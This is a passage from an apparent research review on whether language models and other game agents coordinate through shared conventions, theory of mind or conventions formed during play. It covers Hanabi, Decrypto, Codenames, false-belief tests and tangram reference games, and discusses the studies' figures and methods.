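R3D2, the text-based Hanabi agent whose scores the language models did not reach, learned by ordinary self-play. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) changed how positions and moves are represented. The standard software describes a position as a long string of bits and offers a numbered list of moves, and both change completely when another player joins. R3D2 reads a description of the position in words and each legal move as a short phrase, such as "reveal blue 2". A small language model turns both into numbers, which the agent uses to estimate the move's value. Because the agent evaluates moves one by one, it can handle any number of them.

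One version of R3D2 trained on a mix of games with two to five players. It learned competitive strategies for every team size, with the same training budget as versions trained on a single size. Agents trained for one size could also join teams of another size.

In two-player games, R3D2 agents from different training runs scored about as well together as with copies of themselves. With more players, teams drawn from different runs scored lower than teams of copies, partly because more of the players had not trained together, but they still scored above 15 points. R3D2 also did well with off-belief learning agents, which it had not trained with.

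Sudhakar and colleagues' explanation is that two positions that differ only in colour look almost the same in text, so the agent treats them alike without needing a list of symmetries. In their comparison, an agent with text descriptions but a fixed list of moves did better with strangers than the standard agent but worse than R3D2, so describing the position in text explains only part of the improvement. Agents that use text could also still develop a code such as "blue means play the leftmost card". The R3D2 agents all started from the same pretrained language model, which may have made separate runs more likely to settle on the same choices. The researchers ran each method only three times, which is too few to tell how often R3D2 runs would disagree.

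### Mixed teams of language models

Ramesh and colleagues had language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five, with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini. Each model kept its own notes between turns. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player teams, the one Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

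The Simplified Action Decoder agents did far worse with each other than any of them did with itself. The language models showed no such drop, perhaps because they already shared conventions. It is equally plausible, and simpler, that they mostly took hints literally and so had no codes that could clash. A stronger player would then just make better moves on its own turns. First-level off-belief agents average almost 21 points in two-player games without conventions, so scores of 11 to 15 don't require any. In the o4-mini game from the previous section, the players often failed to act on a hint's implied meaning.

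Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It covers one pair of models, and only teams in which a single stronger player joins weaker ones. When interests conflict, the results of mixed teams also don't always fall in between. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated with their own copies, but that cooperation gave way to mutual betrayal whenever the partner was an 8-billion-parameter model.

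### Does similar training text supply the conventions?

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, so they might start with the same conventions without being trained together. If so, pairs of different models should do well where human language supplies a convention and badly otherwise.

Two earlier results fit this pattern. In Codenames, where clues depend on ordinary word associations, Stephenson and colleagues found little difference in performance between pairs of different language models and pairs of copies of the same model. Pairs of different models often misread each other in the cat-and-dog game, where models can't learn from any text whether "light on" means a cat.

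In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models play a word-guessing game with themselves and with each other. They used 23 open-weight models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model gave clues to all 23, including itself, for a total of 529 ordered pairs. The clue-giver received a letter, chose a secret word beginning with it and gave a one-word hint. The guesser tried to name the word from the letter and the hint. Each game had 26 rounds, one per letter.

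The researchers separately measured how similarly two models represent language inside their networks. They fed both models the same 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, recorded the activity in each layer, and computed a score called centred kernel alignment. The score is high when passages that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Averaged over all pairs of layers, it ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. They then fitted

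Y_ij = α + β · similarity_ij + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

where Y_ij is the number of correct guesses and ε_ij is random error. The terms u_i and v_j absorb each model's general tendency to do well or badly, so that β reflects how well the two models suit each other.

The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. The link also held when the researchers measured similarity with mathematical texts or questions about common misconceptions. It was strongest for the early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared understanding of words and their meanings matters most.

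The most similar pairs include models playing with themselves, so the researchers checked whether those pairs alone explained the result. In word guessing and three games about money or numbers, similarity was still the strongest predictor after they accounted for identical pairs, whether the two models shared a family or a method of splitting text, and how much they differed in size. Similarity also remained a predictor in a separate analysis that controlled for differences in general knowledge.

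These results support a weaker version of the explanation. Models seem to share associations to varying degrees, some pairs far more than others. If ordinary training text gave every model the same conventions, similarity would make little difference. But similarity may not be the cause, and Potter and colleagues could not measure how much training text two models shared. Shared habits may also help a pair as much as clear hints do. If two models both tend to think of "zebra" for the letter z, the guesser may succeed with little help from the hint. The researchers controlled for similar behaviour in the other three games but not in this one.

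The older word-embedding agents show that learning from ordinary text is not enough to work well with a new partner. GloVe and Word2Vec were both trained on large collections of English, yet in Codenames, agents using one often misinterpreted clues from agents using the other, and embedding agents fail when paired with each other in Decrypto too. In Hanabi, a model may also fail to apply human conventions at the right moment, even if its training text described them.

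### Reading a small difference between self-play and cross-play

Researchers usually subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. As Wolski and colleagues describe the practice, a large difference indicates that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions, and a small difference indicates that they coordinate as well with new partners as with familiar ones. This interpretation of a large difference is fairly safe when the agents are competent, but a small difference needs more careful interpretation.

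A small difference between self-play and cross-play scores means little without the scores themselves, because agents that can barely play will also show a small difference. In an early attempt at k-level reasoning, a method in which each agent learns to play with the agent one level below, Hu and colleagues got first-level Hanabi agents that averaged 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play.

A small difference between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't show that agents use no conventions, either. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures convention use in Hanabi more directly. For every card an agent plays, the researchers calculate the chance that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then average these chances and subtract the actual failure rate. For first-level off-belief agents, the literal calculation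 predicts that 7.8% of plays will fail, and the agents do 1.6 percentage points better than that. At the fifth level, the prediction is 24.1% and the agents do 21.7 points better. Their plays look risky from the literal information but almost always succeed, so they must be inferring more from their partners' choice of hints. The measure rises at every level, although the cross-play scores of the first four levels stay within half a point of self-play. These agents use conventions heavily but lose little when paired with one another, because their training leads them to the same conventions.

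A positive value doesn't prove that both players follow a convention, since it can also arise when a partner prefers to hint at playable cards. But the measure can show where the extra meaning lies. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, prevented agents from playing cards in situations where the agents did much better than the literal prediction. Blocking plays in one such situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because the agents conveyed the same meaning elsewhere. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the separate reductions.

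The choice of partners matters most when testing whether an agent can play with strangers. Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 with one another despite being trained separately, but they had all learned to use number hints to mean "play this card". They averaged only 4.05 with an agent that Hu and colleagues had trained to use a colour-based code by giving it a small extra reward for colour hints early in training. Fourth-level off-belief agents scored 21.78 with the colour-hinting agent, but only 14.46 with one that used number hints. A test limited to one training method would have missed these differences, and a high score on such a test is even weaker evidence that an agent can play well with humans.

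An average score can also hide groups of agents that understand one another perfectly. In the cat-and-dog game, self-play agents form two such groups, one for each meaning of the light, but the average is near 0. *ConventionPlay* (2026) therefore uses the scores of every pair of agents to find sets of compatible strategies.

If language models score almost as well in Codenames or Hanabi with a new partner as with themselves, that shows only that the models tested suit each other. To test whether they can play with unfamiliar partners, researchers have to include models whose associations differ. Knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to this, since the least similar pair that Potter and colleagues found was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

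## Does winning require reasoning about another player's mind?

Two players may win because each worked out what the other knew and intended, or because the same words remind them of the same things, so their choices match without such reasoning. The games covered so far rarely separate these explanations, because the most natural clue is often the one the partner needs. In Decrypto, however, an eavesdropper hears every clue, so the most natural one can lose the game.

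### Clues for one listener and against another

Two teams compete in the board game, but Lupu and colleagues built a version for three players: a clue-giver, a guesser and an eavesdropper. The clue-giver and the guesser see four numbered keywords, which stay the same all game and are hidden from the eavesdropper. Each turn, the clue-giver draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a clue for each digit, in order. The clues must refer to what the keywords mean, not to their spelling or sound. The guesser and the eavesdropper guess the code independently, and then everyone learns it.

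A wrong answer from the guesser is a miscommunication, and a right answer from the eavesdropper is an interception. The team loses after two miscommunications or two interceptions, and wins if it survives eight turns. On the first turn, the eavesdropper can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes. After that, it knows which digit each earlier clue belonged to.

Suppose the keywords are 1 "star", 2 "jazz", 3 "thunder" and 4 "plane", and the earlier clues for digit 3 were "lightning" and "Zeus". The new code is 4-1-3. "Storm" would be an easy clue for "thunder", but the eavesdropper could match it to "lightning" without knowing the keyword. Lupu and colleagues suggest the clues "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". "Two" refers to "plane" because a geometric plane has two dimensions. "Clone" refers to "star" because programmers can clone or star a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. "AC/DC"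 refers to "thunder" because the band recorded the song "Thunderstruck".

The researchers chose these clues for readers of a computer science paper, who probably know GitHub, and expected that others might get from "clone" to "star" through the clone troopers in Star Wars. "AC/DC" is riskier than it looks, because the letters also stand for two kinds of electric current, and an eavesdropper who remembers "lightning" might connect the two.

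Lupu and colleagues extended the Rational Speech Act model to show what the best possible guesser would take into account. If good clues are equally easy to find for every code, the guesser should give code m, after hearing clues u, the probability

P(m | u) ∝ L(m | u)^(λβ) × (1 − E(m | u))^(λε)

L is the probability the literal guesser assigns to the code, and E is the chance that the eavesdropper names it. β and ε are weights for how much a miscommunication or an interception would hurt on this turn, and λ is how strongly the clue-giver favours the best clues.

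Suppose codes A and B fit the clues equally well, so L is 0.5 for each, and the eavesdropper would name A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1. With all weights at 1, A gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The guesser should choose B with 82% confidence, because a clue-giver who meant A would have looked for clues that gave less away. If there have been no interceptions before the eighth turn, a single interception on that turn cannot lose the game, so ε is 0 and A and B are equally likely again.

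To play perfectly, the guesser therefore has to consider what the clue-giver thinks the eavesdropper will make of the clues, but a team can win with far weaker play.

### Winning without a model of anyone

Lupu and colleagues also wrote simple programs based on GloVe and Word2Vec, the word embeddings used by some of the Codenames agents. The clue-giver searches a list of 5,696 nouns for the K closest to a keyword, removes any that are closer to another keyword, and picks one of the rest at random. The guesser assigns each clue to the closest keyword. If both use the same embedding, the guesser is always right. The programs don't represent the eavesdropper or a partner who might associate words differently.

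Raising K makes the clues more obscure, which hinders the eavesdropper but not a guesser with the same embedding, so such a team can become extremely strong. A guesser with the other embedding soon struggles to interpret the clues as K rises. For example, the 50th closest noun to "fire" in GloVe is "oil", which is not among the 1,000 closest in Word2Vec. Once K passed 128, most games that paired a GloVe player with a Word2Vec player ended in miscommunication. At K = 16 the clues were plain enough for these mixed teams to play well, and they outperformed all the language models in the main comparison. The embedding players still did badly when paired with a language model.

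Lupu and colleagues describe two programs with the same embedding as sharing "perfect" theory of mind, which seems generous. The programs succeed as two people with the same codebook would, and neither could notice or correct a wrong belief about the other. The paper's results show that teammates can win at Decrypto, even against a capable eavesdropper, without reasoning about each other or the eavesdropper.

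Agents that learn by trial and error can find similar shortcuts. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. The reward depends only on the accuracy of the predictions, so the game appears to test only how well agents model one another. Agents that had a memory and could see their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97. Agents that received no information during the game still scored about 9, because they had trained together and settled into fixed patterns of action that they could predict without watching one another.

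The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with programs that cycled through the actions from a random starting point. Scores fell to between 4 and 5 points for every type of agent. When agents trained with such partners from the beginning, those with a memory learned to watch their partners and predict their moves. So agents with a memory could model a partner, but had not learned to when a fixed pattern was enough.

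The same group found that agents with a memory do no better at two-player Hanabi than agents without one. A larger audit by Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), measured a difference of only 0.28, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that agents can play without following a partner's reasons from turn to turn, but it doesn't show that Hanabi never rewards doing so. Agents in the earlier study could see the entire discard pile at every turn, which left less to remember, and the audit's training methods may have failed to make good use of memory.

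### Language models and human clues

Language models tended to lose at Decrypto because their clues were too obvious. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B had already given "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" as clues for "house". When one more interception would lose it the game, it chose "shelter". The model noted that the new clue should differ from the old ones, but it looked for another near-synonym instead of a different kind of association.

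Other mistakes had little to do with the eavesdropper. One copy of the model gave the clue "biology" for "cell", and another copy matched it to "mother". An eavesdropping copy worked out which keyword each clue belonged to and then wrote the digits in the wrong order. Rewording the instructions made little difference. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with two Llama models, and game length depended mainly on which model was playing.

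To compare models with people, the researchers recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B. They then replayed the human clues with a model or an embedding program as the guesser, keeping the original eavesdropper's guesses. The table shows totals over the ten games, averaged over three runs.

| Guesser | Miscommunications (at most 20) | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
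| The original human partner | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 |
| GloVe program | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |
| Word2Vec program | 20 | 0% | 2.7 |

The embedding programs lost every game, although they had beaten the language models when paired with each other. Their earlier success depended on the partner's associations, and people have different ones.

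The comparison between Claude and the human guessers is less clear. People won more than twice as often, but that was four games out of ten against Claude's average of 1.7, and Claude made only slightly more miscommunications. The replays also put every model at a disadvantage. The clue-givers chose their words for a particular person and could adjust when that person misunderstood. In a replay, the clues are still based on the original guesser's mistakes rather than the model's. A model with a live partner might therefore do better, although the weaker models were so far behind that this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

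The researchers also replayed the games with different eavesdroppers. DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes and the GloVe program intercepted nine, but each reduced the human teams' win rate to 20%. The GloVe program only averages the embeddings of the earlier clues for each digit and looks for the closest match, so even good eavesdropping doesn't require reasoning about what the clue-giver is thinking.

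### Three questions about belief

Because the score shows so little about how a team wins, Lupu and colleagues also stopped the games to ask the models questions. They adapted two experiments from child psychology. In one, a child sees a box of Smarties sweets and discovers that it contains pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the box before it was opened, and what another child would think. To pass, the child has to set aside what they now know.

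In the Decrypto version, the hidden keywords take the place of the pencils. On each turn after the first, the researchers put three separate questions to the model playing the eavesdropper:

1. What are the four keywords?
2. Here are the real keywords. What did you think they were before you saw them?
3. Here are the real keywords. What would a second eavesdropper think they were before seeing them?

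Question 2 tests whether the model recognises that its own belief has changed, and question 3 tests whether it can attribute a false belief to someone else. The scores cover only the turns on which the model's answer to question 1 was wrong. The lenient rule accepts any answer other than the real keywords, while the strict rule requires the answer to match the model's answer to question 1. Most models did well under the lenient rule, but none scored above 10% under the strict one.

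The other experiment tests perspective taking. It is based on a task by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which a child has to say how a model of three mountains looks from someone else's position. After the clue-giver gave its clues, the researchers asked it to predict the eavesdropper's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted an interception on almost every turn, but the true rate was about 52%.

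Llama 3.1 70B also did slightly better than the newer reasoning models on the questions about belief, so Lupu and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had become worse at these tasks. They called the perspective-taking result a double failure because the models had ignored the limits of what the eavesdropper knew and had also chosen clues that they expected it to decode.

The strict scores are weak evidence about theory of mind. The researchers asked each question separately, without showing the model its earlier answers. For question 2, the model therefore had to arrive at the same four guesses again from the clues, whereas a person could remember them. "Lightning" and "Zeus" could suggest "thunder", "storm" or "sky". If a model repeated each guess half the time, independently, all four would match only about 6% of the time. The strict rule is even harder to justify for question 3,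 because a second eavesdropper could reasonably make different guesses.

As a control, the researchers could ask question 1 again in slightly different words, without revealing the keywords, and see how often the model gives the same answer. If it rarely does, a low strict score shows only that its answers are unstable.

The lenient rule has the opposite fault, since even a nonsensical answer passes. It is still closer to what the children had to do, and most models passed under it. A summary of the conference version by Lupu and colleagues compares the models' shortcomings with those of children under five, but that comparison doesn't fit the belief questions very well.

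The perspective-taking figures also look worse than they are, because the prompt asks for a single code. If the eavesdropper finds the right code about half the time and spreads its mistakes over many others, the right code is usually the best prediction. Even a forecaster who understood the eavesdropper perfectly might predict the right code on almost every turn and be correct about 52% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, the one model that predicted fewer interceptions, predicted the eavesdropper's guess less accurately than the others.

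The models' written reasoning is much stronger evidence. In one game, the keywords were "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage", and the code was 1-4-3. On the first turn, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the clues "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". When asked to predict the eavesdropper's guess, it listed the four keywords among the things the eavesdropper knew. OpenAI's o1 made a similar mistake, and still predicted 1-4-3 when the prompt stressed that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords. Llama 3.1 70B correctly wrote that the guess would probably be random. Claude and o1 each lost track of who knew what within a single answer, so inconsistency between separate prompts cannot explain their errors.

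Lupu and colleagues suggest that training on problems with definite answers may discourage models from concluding that a player can only guess, but they did not test this. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favorable to reasoning models, reporting that they cope better with altered versions of the usual tests and often consider a character's perspective without being told to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still cites Decrypto as a case where reasoning models do worse. The Decrypto results discussed here are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026.

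### Asking players for their reasons

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had fourteen language models each play 30 to 50 five-player games of Hanabi with copies of themselves. During the game, a player giving a hint had to write down its reason and how it expected the other player to interpret the hint. The player who received the hint wrote down what it thought the reason was.

After the game, another language model compared these statements. The first-order score measures how closely the recipient's interpretation matched the clue-giver's reason, and the second-order score measures how closely it matched what the clue-giver had predicted. The table shows five of the fourteen models, with game scores converted from the study's 100-point scale to Hanabi's usual 25-point scale.

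| Model | Game score (out of 25) | First-order score (out of 100) | Second-order score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | 87 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 84 | 72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.9 | 73 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 82 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 62 | 21 |

Across the fourteen models, the game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and at 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues concluded that interpreting a partner's hint matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own. With only fourteen models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. A more capable model is also likely to both explain hints better and play better, even if the explanations have no effect on its play.

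Understanding hints was clearly not enough to play well. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest second-order score of all the models and a good first-order score, but it averaged less than 2 points in the game. Qwen3-30B did worse on both measures of understanding but scored more than twice as many points. Even the best of these game scores is less than half of what the strongest models achieved in the tests by Ramesh and colleagues.

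The measures of understanding are also flawed because copies of one model wrote both statements. If that model tends to explain any hint by saying that the card is playable, the statements will often agree, and the judge will record a successful inference even though neither player had to consider the other. Mixed teams would be a better test because the players would be less likely to give the same stock explanation.

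### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

A player may also describe a partner accurately without using that description to choose the next move. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that agent. They argue that tests designed for people measure only literal theory of mind, because researchers assume that people act on their predictions.

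The paper's main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random falls 1 point per round short of the best possible result. Llama 2 70B Chat, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have fallen short by 0.12 points per round. It actually fell short by 0.86, little better than random play. A simple program that counts the opponent's moves and explores the options systematically fell short by 0.08.

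So a correct answer to a question about beliefs doesn't show that a model uses the belief when it plays, which limits what we can conclude from good results on written tests. For instance, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2025) found that GPT-4 matched adults overall on questions about what one person thinks another person knows, and did better than adults on the most deeply nested ones. Wrong answers, such as those in Decrypto, also don't show that a model would play badly.

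Newer models have also improved on written tests of who knows what. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reran part of a 2023 test of whether models can track what each person learns as people join and leave a group conversation. It found that models had improved substantially but still did worse than humans.

### Changing only what the players know

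The best way to separate shared associations from reasoning about knowledge is to keep the words the same and change only what each player knows. Researchers already apply this idea to stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over whether language models have theory of mind. Michal Kosinski argued that they may, and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief problems as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had challenged the idea in 2023 by changing small details in such problems. In a standard problem, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original version but still attributed the false belief to the person in the altered one.

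Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, turned the same idea into a cooperative game. Two copies of a model play people with different jobs, such as a tailor and a surgeon. They see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and win if they choose the same word without communicating. The researchers vary what the players know while keeping the words fixed.

| What the players know about each other | Expected choice | Reason |
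|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should adapt |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

The prompt also tells both players who knows what. Shared associations are enough to find "stitches" in the first version, but a player who relied on them in the others would miss the expected answer. Fourteen models each played 90 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two versions. Most other models did so in only about 20% to 30% of the games in which one player knew more. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. Usually the better-informed player made the mistake, choosing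 the word for its own job or the one that suited both.

When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost never made the expected choice unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. With that advice, they succeeded in 10% to 30% of games. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without the advice. In many failed games, models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word, like the rock-paper-scissors players that failed to use their own predictions.

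These results are the best evidence so far that a recent model can adapt its choice to a partner's knowledge, and that many smaller models cannot do so reliably. But the study is small, with ten sets of words. It includes no human scores, and every model played with a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have made their associations easier for it to recognise.

The expected answers are also open to dispute. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches", and a surgeon could reason the same way from "fabric". Rocca and colleagues count a match on "stitches" as accidental when neither player knows the other's job, although the match could result from quite sophisticated reasoning. This problem matters less for the failures, because most of them happened when a player chose the word for its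 own job.

In this game the prompt states what each player knows, whereas Hanabi and Decrypto players have to work it out from earlier turns. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) comes closer to requiring this with single-turn Hanabi problems, each designed to test one inference. In one, the player must realise that a partner's hint is about a card that should not be played yet. Another tests whether the player sees a finesse (a hint that relies on another player's inference) where there isn't one. A player who had merely learned that hints often carry extra meaning would fail the second problem.

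A similar experiment in Decrypto could distinguish between the two explanations. The keywords, code and earlier clues would stay the same, but the clue-giver would learn either that the eavesdropper had heard all the earlier clues or that it had just joined. "Storm" is a risky clue for "thunder" in the first case but safe in the second, because the newcomer has no earlier clues to match it with. A clue-giver that relies only on association would give the same clues in both cases, while one that considers what the eavesdropper knows would give plainer clues when the eavesdropper was new.

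The experimenter would then replace the guesser with a model that has the same information but different word associations. If the team's results got much worse, its earlier wins had depended on shared word associations, even if the clue-giver also accounted for the eavesdropper. Scoring the clues, rather than asking the model questions about belief, would avoid the problem of inconsistent answers. The experimenter would still have to repeat each condition several times, because a model's clues vary even when the game stays the same.

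## Do partners build shared conventions, or start with them?

The games discussed so far mostly test associations that the players had before they met. People who keep playing together also invent new ones. To study how they do this, psychologists use tangrams, which are abstract figures without standard names.

### From a long description to a short label

In 1986 Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had eight pairs of people work repeatedly with the same 12 tangrams. The clue-giver described the figures aloud so that the guesser could arrange a second set in the same order. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), Hawkins, Frank and Goodman moved the game online and analysed 83 pairs. The clue-giver described one highlighted figure at a time in a chat window, the guesser clicked on a figure, and both then saw whether the choice was right. Each figure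 came up six times. The program shuffled the figures on every turn, so the clue-giver couldn't identify one by its position.

Descriptions get much shorter over the course of such games. In a 1964 experiment, "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini". Hawkins and colleagues found that people drop whole phrases at a time and tend to keep words that single out one figure. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use at the end 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for a word picked at random. Different pairs settled on different labels, and each pair kept using its own.

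Practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. In a 1992 experiment, people who repeatedly described the same figures for an imagined future partner did not shorten their descriptions. With a real partner, the clue-giver responds to signs of understanding. In the online game, clue-givers shortened their next description of a figure less after a wrong guess than after a right one. Guessers also had less to ask as the game went on, and the share who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

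*From partners to populations* explains why messages get shorter with an extension of the Rational Speech Act model in which the clue-giver is unsure what words mean to the partner. Suppose there are two figures, and the clue-giver knows two words for the target. Each word has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the partner and a 45% chance of meaning the other figure. One word alone misleads the partner 45% of the time, but two words both point to the wrong figure only 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of the time. About half the time the two words contradict each other and the partner learns nothing, but in the model this is less harmful than a false belief. Saying both words is therefore worth the effort at first. Each success makes the clue-giver more confident of both words, until one works about as well as two and the second is no longer worth the effort.

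### Pacts and conventions

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact in 1996. The pact is temporary and specific to the two partners who made it. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, clue-givers went back to long descriptions when a newcomer replaced the guesser after six rounds, then shortened them again. Outsiders who overhear only the final labels often cannot understand them.

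A community convention, by contrast, works between strangers. Someone who orders an espresso expects the staff at any café to know the word. Pacts can grow into conventions. In a 2010 study, people in groups of eight played a drawing game with each other member in turn. They started afresh with their first few partners, but with later partners their opening drawings looked more and more like the ones they had settled on before. The study had only four groups, so the result is suggestive at best.

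Researchers don't use these words consistently, and many call a pact an "ad hoc convention". The difference between a pact and a community convention matters for AI because language models have already learned many community conventions from text. Two copies of a model may use the same words for a figure because they agreed on them during the game, or because both would have used those words with anyone.

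Studies of these games rely mainly on three measures. Accuracy is the share of turns on which the guesser picks the target. Message length is the number of words or characters in a description. The third is how far the wording stays the same, either between partners or from one description of a figure to the next. For the second kind, Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, introduced the word novelty rate:

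word novelty rate = (words added or replaced) ÷ (words in the previous description)

Dropped words don't count toward the novelty rate. If "upside-down martini glass" becomes "martini", the rate is 0. If it becomes "cocktail glass", one of the three original words has been replaced, so the rate is ⅓. When people form a pact about what to call something, accuracy rises while the length and novelty of their descriptions fall. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of 163 human pairs, also measured how quickly the guesser chose.

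### Models that understood short labels but did not make them

Hua and Artzi tested five models from 2023 and early 2024 that could process images. The game used four similar photographs, each of which came up six times. When the models gave the clues and weren't told to be brief, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer messages as the game went on, while the two weaker models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, kept theirs the same length.

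Hua and Artzi then gave the models increasingly specific instructions. When told to condense their messages from turn to turn, the three stronger models did so but kept introducing new words. The messages became both shorter and more consistent only when the prompt also told the models to reuse words from their earlier messages and to stop changing a message once it could get no shorter. These instructions described almost exactly what people do without being told.

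GPT-4 did much better as a guesser. It read messages from recorded games between people, whose messages got shorter as they formed pacts. When GPT-4 was given the whole history, its accuracy was 88.9% in the first round and 91.2% in the last. When it saw each message in isolation, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the late messages were harder to understand on their own and that GPT-4 could use the history to interpret them.

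Difficulty interpreting images might have caused some of the models' failures, so Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, replaced the pictures with names of everyday objects. The clue-giver had to describe a dustpan, for instance, without saying "pan". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller models still failed to form shared conventions, and their messages often grew longer. Slightly newer models did no better with tangrams. In a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell, summarised in *TRACE* (2026), human pairs improved from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds, but pairs of models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, formed no comparable conventions.

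The human standard in these comparisons is somewhat idealised. Hua and colleagues recruited 200 people as clue-givers but left 35.5% of them out of the comparison because they kept changing their wording. Some had apparently thought the instructions required a new description each time. The models therefore fell short of a group that included only people who adapted.

### Artificial pairs as a control

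Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) asked in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* whether the wording two models share comes from playing together. They compared 45 pairs of GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recorded games.

Both players see a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, but only the clue-giver sees which one is the target. The guesser may ask questions. A right answer earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong answer loses two points and the round continues. Models can't click on a piece, so the guesser reports its choice using the two-letter tag on each piece. The players must never mention these tags to each other. Neither the people nor the models were told to be brief.

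Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs to separate pacts from common vocabulary. They matched a round from one session with a round from another, in which different players described the same target at about the same stage of the game. Both players had experience describing that target, but not with each other. If partners share words because of what they said to each other earlier, the artificial pairs should share fewer words than real partners do.

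| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that succeeded | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per successful round, first 20 rounds | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Turns per successful round, whole session | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Clue-giver's words, first time a piece is the target | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Clue-giver's words, second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |
| Turns with shared wording, real pairs | about 20% | 98% |
| Turns with shared wording, artificial pairs | close to none | 98% |

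By the second mention, people had shortened their descriptions by 47% and GPT-5 by less than 4%. People arrived at labels such as "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote things like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The artificial pairs show that GPT-5 would have used much the same words with a partner it had never met, so the far greater overlap within GPT-5 pairs is not evidence that they were better aligned than the human pairs.

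The flat word count is much better evidence than the turn count that the pairs did not adapt. A GPT-5 guesser had to announce that it knew the answer before choosing, so a round took at least two turns. The pairs averaged 2.03 turns from the start, so they had almost no room to use fewer.

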